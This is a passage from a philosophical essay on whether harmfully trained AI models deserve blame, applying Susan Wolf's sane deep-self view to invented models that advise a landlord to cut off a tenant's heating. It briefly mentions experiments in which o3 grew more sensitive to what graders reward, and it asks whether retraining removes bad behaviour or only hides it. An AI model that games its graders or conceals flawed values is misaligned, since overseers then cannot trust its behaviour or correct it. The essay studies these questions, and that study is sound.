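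Altehenger and colleagues reply to a similar argument by Hakli and Mäkelä, who say that robots can't be responsible because engineers gave them their characters. They reply that if evil neuroscientists made Travis ruthless, it might be unfair to sanction him, but he is still ruthless, and his running a man over still shows it. This reply works for attributability but leaves accountability open, where manipulation is most likely to matter.

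Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, relates designed machines to the manipulation cases that historicists use. Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed, had earlier values that were replaced, while a machine that engineers build from scratch has no earlier values. This is why Fischer can excuse an adult whom others manipulate but not someone whose makers gave him his character at the start. Watson saw even less difference between design and ordinary development, writing in 1999 that if being determined by another agent's purposes takes away freedom, being determined by nature does too.

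Gudmunsen disagrees with both of them. Drawing on work by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, Gudmunsen asks whether another agent's action is the main source of what the machine does. You are the source of your journey home if your decision to go is the most reliable cause of it. If a kidnapper would have taken you home whatever you decided, he is the source. Similarly, a designed machine isn't autonomous if its designer's action is the most reliable cause of what it does. But design doesn't always rule out autonomy, and Gudmunsen thinks machines that evolve might become responsible for what they do.

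Fine-tuning changes an existing model, so a model that behaved well beforehand is more like Beth than like a machine that engineers build from scratch. Fischer's reason for not excusing designed agents therefore wouldn't apply to it, provided its earlier good behaviour came from something that deserves to be called its values.

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada gives a reason for excusing some machines that doesn't depend on manipulation. Before a reinforcement learning agent can learn anything, a designer or biology must determine what counts as rewarding. An agent that gets more reward for cheese than for grapes might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which action leads to cheese. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will choose cheese. It can't learn to care more about grapes either,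 because the reward is the standard by which it learns.

Suppose the agent gets its reward for harming people. It can't knowingly and competently do good, and it can't learn to abandon its aim. Sripada concludes that it isn't morally responsible for the harm. Giving it a second reward function to choose the first would only raise the same problem about the second. Designers could also tell it to do whatever morality requires, but they could just as easily have told it to do whatever its selfish interests require, and then no moral argument would sway it.

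People who start with different opinions can come to agree when they see enough evidence, because they use a standard of accuracy to decide which opinions to give up. Sripada argues that an agent's reward is like that standard rather than like an opinion, so the agent could not correct a bad aim through experience in the same way.

Sripada thinks the conclusion covers every reinforcement learning agent, and would cover human beings if we turned out to be such agents, which he considers an open empirical question. Wolf could accept it for the agent rewarded for harm, because an agent that can do the right thing only by mistake lacks the ability that her Reason View requires. But she could not accept it for every such agent. If an agent's reward leads it to do the right thing for the right reasons, she would not require that it also be able to do wrong. Sripada's main example is an agent with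 a bad aim, so he needs a further argument to show that an agent with a good aim isn't responsible either.

It is also unclear how well the argument fits language models. A grader's scores shape a model during training, but the finished model may not be trying to earn them, just as an adult who learned good manners to get sweets may no longer want sweets. The experiments with o3 suggest, however, that some models do become more sensitive to what a grader rewards. Sripada's argument applies most directly to a model that aims for high scores.

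### Two invented models

Under Wolf's test, the central question is how much each harmful model can recognise about right and wrong. Without asking this, Courtenage would excuse nearly all harmful models, and Altehenger and colleagues would call many of them ruthless. Wolf wrote about people, so applying her test to models is an inference from her view, and it assumes that a model could be blameworthy.

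Suppose developers build two models that give equally harmful advice. They train one, the fine-tuned model, on ordinary human text before fine-tuning it to hurt people. They train the other, the isolated model, only on text that praises cruelty. A landlord asks each model how to get rid of an elderly tenant, and both suggest cutting off her heating in January. Both can predict that she will be cold and frightened and may fall ill.

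The fine-tuned model learned from tenants' complaints, court judgments and novels about neglected old people. It can probably explain what is wrong with its advice if asked. The retraining experiments suggest that harmful fine-tuning leaves this knowledge largely in place. The model therefore can't be excused for ignorance, as JoJo might be. Any excuse would have to be that it can't act on this knowledge, or that it gives the knowledge no weight.

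A model fine-tuned toward harmful goals is more like Harris or the psychopath than JoJo. Harris could care about suffering as a boy. The model resembles him if it used to behave well even when nobody was rewarding it, since moral reasons may once have guided it too. If its moral knowledge only ever helped it predict what people would write, it is more like the idealised psychopath. The facsimile problem makes it hard to tell which. The comparison with Harris is incomplete, because we pity him for what his parents did to him and have no similar reason to think that fine-tuning hurts a model.

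The isolated model is closer to JoJo. It knows that the tenant will suffer, but it learned only from material in which her suffering would count in the landlord's favour. It has the cognitive half of what Wolf calls sanity without the normative half. If it also can't come to see what is wrong with its advice, Wolf should exempt it from blame.

Such a model would be hard to build, however. An author who admires a torturer for ignoring his victims' pleas has to mention the pleas, and a model could learn from them that the victims think they are owed something better. To prevent this, developers would have to remove nearly everything people say when someone hurts them, and the model would then understand people badly. The harmful models in the experiments had all first learned from a lot of ordinary text. So few harmful models are likely to have JoJo's excuse in practice.

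Faraci and Shoemaker objected that JoJo may only be ignorant, not unable to learn, and the same objection applies to the isolated model. But researchers could test the model, as nobody can test JoJo, by including a tenant's account of a winter without heating in a conversation and seeing whether the model then treats suffering as a reason against other cruel plans, such as one to frighten a child. If it did, that would suggest it already had the ability and lacked only the experience. If no conversation had this effect but further training did, it would be more natural to say the training gave the model a new ability.

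Researchers could also measure how much ordinary text the model needed before its advice changed. On Faraci and Shoemaker's difficulty hypothesis, a model that needed a million stories would be less blameworthy than one that needed three. But the model might infer from the tenant's account what answer the researchers wanted and give it, so they would have to check whether its advice also changed when it had no sign of what they preferred.

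JoJo also differs from both models in that he clearly has a deep self, while a model may have nothing so settled, as the conflicting self-descriptions of the harmful Qwen models suggest. A model that hurts people without any stable view of what it should be is more like Frankfurt's wanton than like JoJo. It would then fail the first part of Wolf's sane deep-self view, so there would be no need to ask whether it is sane.

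### A model trained to be good

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The Prindle Institute's *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude's Constitution* quotes the passage where Anthropic hopes Claude will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". Suppose this training works so well that the model could not advise the landlord to cut off the heating. According to Wolf's asymmetry, the model could deserve credit for refusing, even though it had no more control over its training than the isolated model did.

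Altehenger and colleagues also think a machine can deserve praise, and they treat bad conduct the same way. They say a healthcare robot shows good will if it acts from an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering, and a combat drone shows ill will if its only desire is to kill people. Wolf would first ask whether the drone could recognise that killing people is wrong. If Courtenage is right that design takes away control, a model deserves neither credit for good conduct nor blame for bad conduct.

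On Wolf's view, a model earns credit for refusing to help cut off a tenant's heating only if it refuses because it appreciates what the cold would do to her. If developers had instead drilled it to refuse whenever someone asks how to turn off a tenant's heating, it might also refuse to help a landlord shut down a boiler that was leaking carbon monoxide into her flat. Its refusal to help freeze her would still be correct, but it would give us little reason to praise the model.

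The constitution also allows that training may have left a model with bad values. When Anthropic announced the document, it explained that Claude should for now generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Wolf's discussion of JoJo helps explain why a model might not find such flaws through its own reflection. It might judge a flawed value by that same value and see nothing wrong, whereas someone with different values might notice the problem. The people overseeing the model may have blind spots too. If a society like the Hittite lord's had trained a model to be good, the overseers would probably have approved of what the model said about slavery.

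### What an exemption leaves open

An exempt model can be just as dangerous as a blameworthy one. The tenant is equally cold whichever kind of model advised her landlord. Strawson's objective attitude allows restraint and training, and people can take it toward a model too. They can stop using the model or limit what it can access without first deciding that it deserves this.

Exempting a model from blame may even strengthen the case for restricting it. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) points out that a driver who pleads incompetence may avoid a speeding fine but lose her licence. A person who successfully pleads insanity also loses some of the freedom other people have. Fleig-Goldstein thinks an AI system is accountable for breaking a norm only if it is committed to that norm, which involves being ready to accept criticism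 and try to do better. The isolated model has no such commitment to sparing people pain, and this is as good a reason to keep it from running a housing office as it is to excuse it from blame.

Exempting the model does not exempt the people who trained it. JoJo's father may be fully to blame for what he taught his son, and developers who deliberately trained a model only on praise of cruelty could hardly use its ignorance as a defence. The landlord is also to blame if he follows the advice.

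Retraining a model doesn't require that the model deserve it either, but it could raise a different moral problem. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could in principle be a person without being able to feel anything, and that it would then have moral claims on us. Changing such a system's values without its agreement might wrong it, even if it were exempt from blame. They don't believe any current system is such a person. For now, the more pressing question is whether retraining removes the bad behaviour or only hides it.

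Blaming a model may seem pointless if it can be restrained and retrained anyway. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, distinguish whether blaming AI systems has a point from whether the systems are blameworthy. They reject blaming in order to make the guilty suffer, and they doubt that blame could harm current systems, which probably feel no pain. They are more hopeful about other uses of blame, including changing how the system behaves. But an angry user's complaint will usually have no lasting effect on a model unless its developers use it in training.

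Retraining could also end the exemption. If the isolated model came to recognise that the tenant's suffering counts against the landlord's plan, and became able to act on this, it would no longer be in JoJo's position. It still wouldn't be to blame for its earlier advice, but on Wolf's view it could be to blame if it gave the same advice again.
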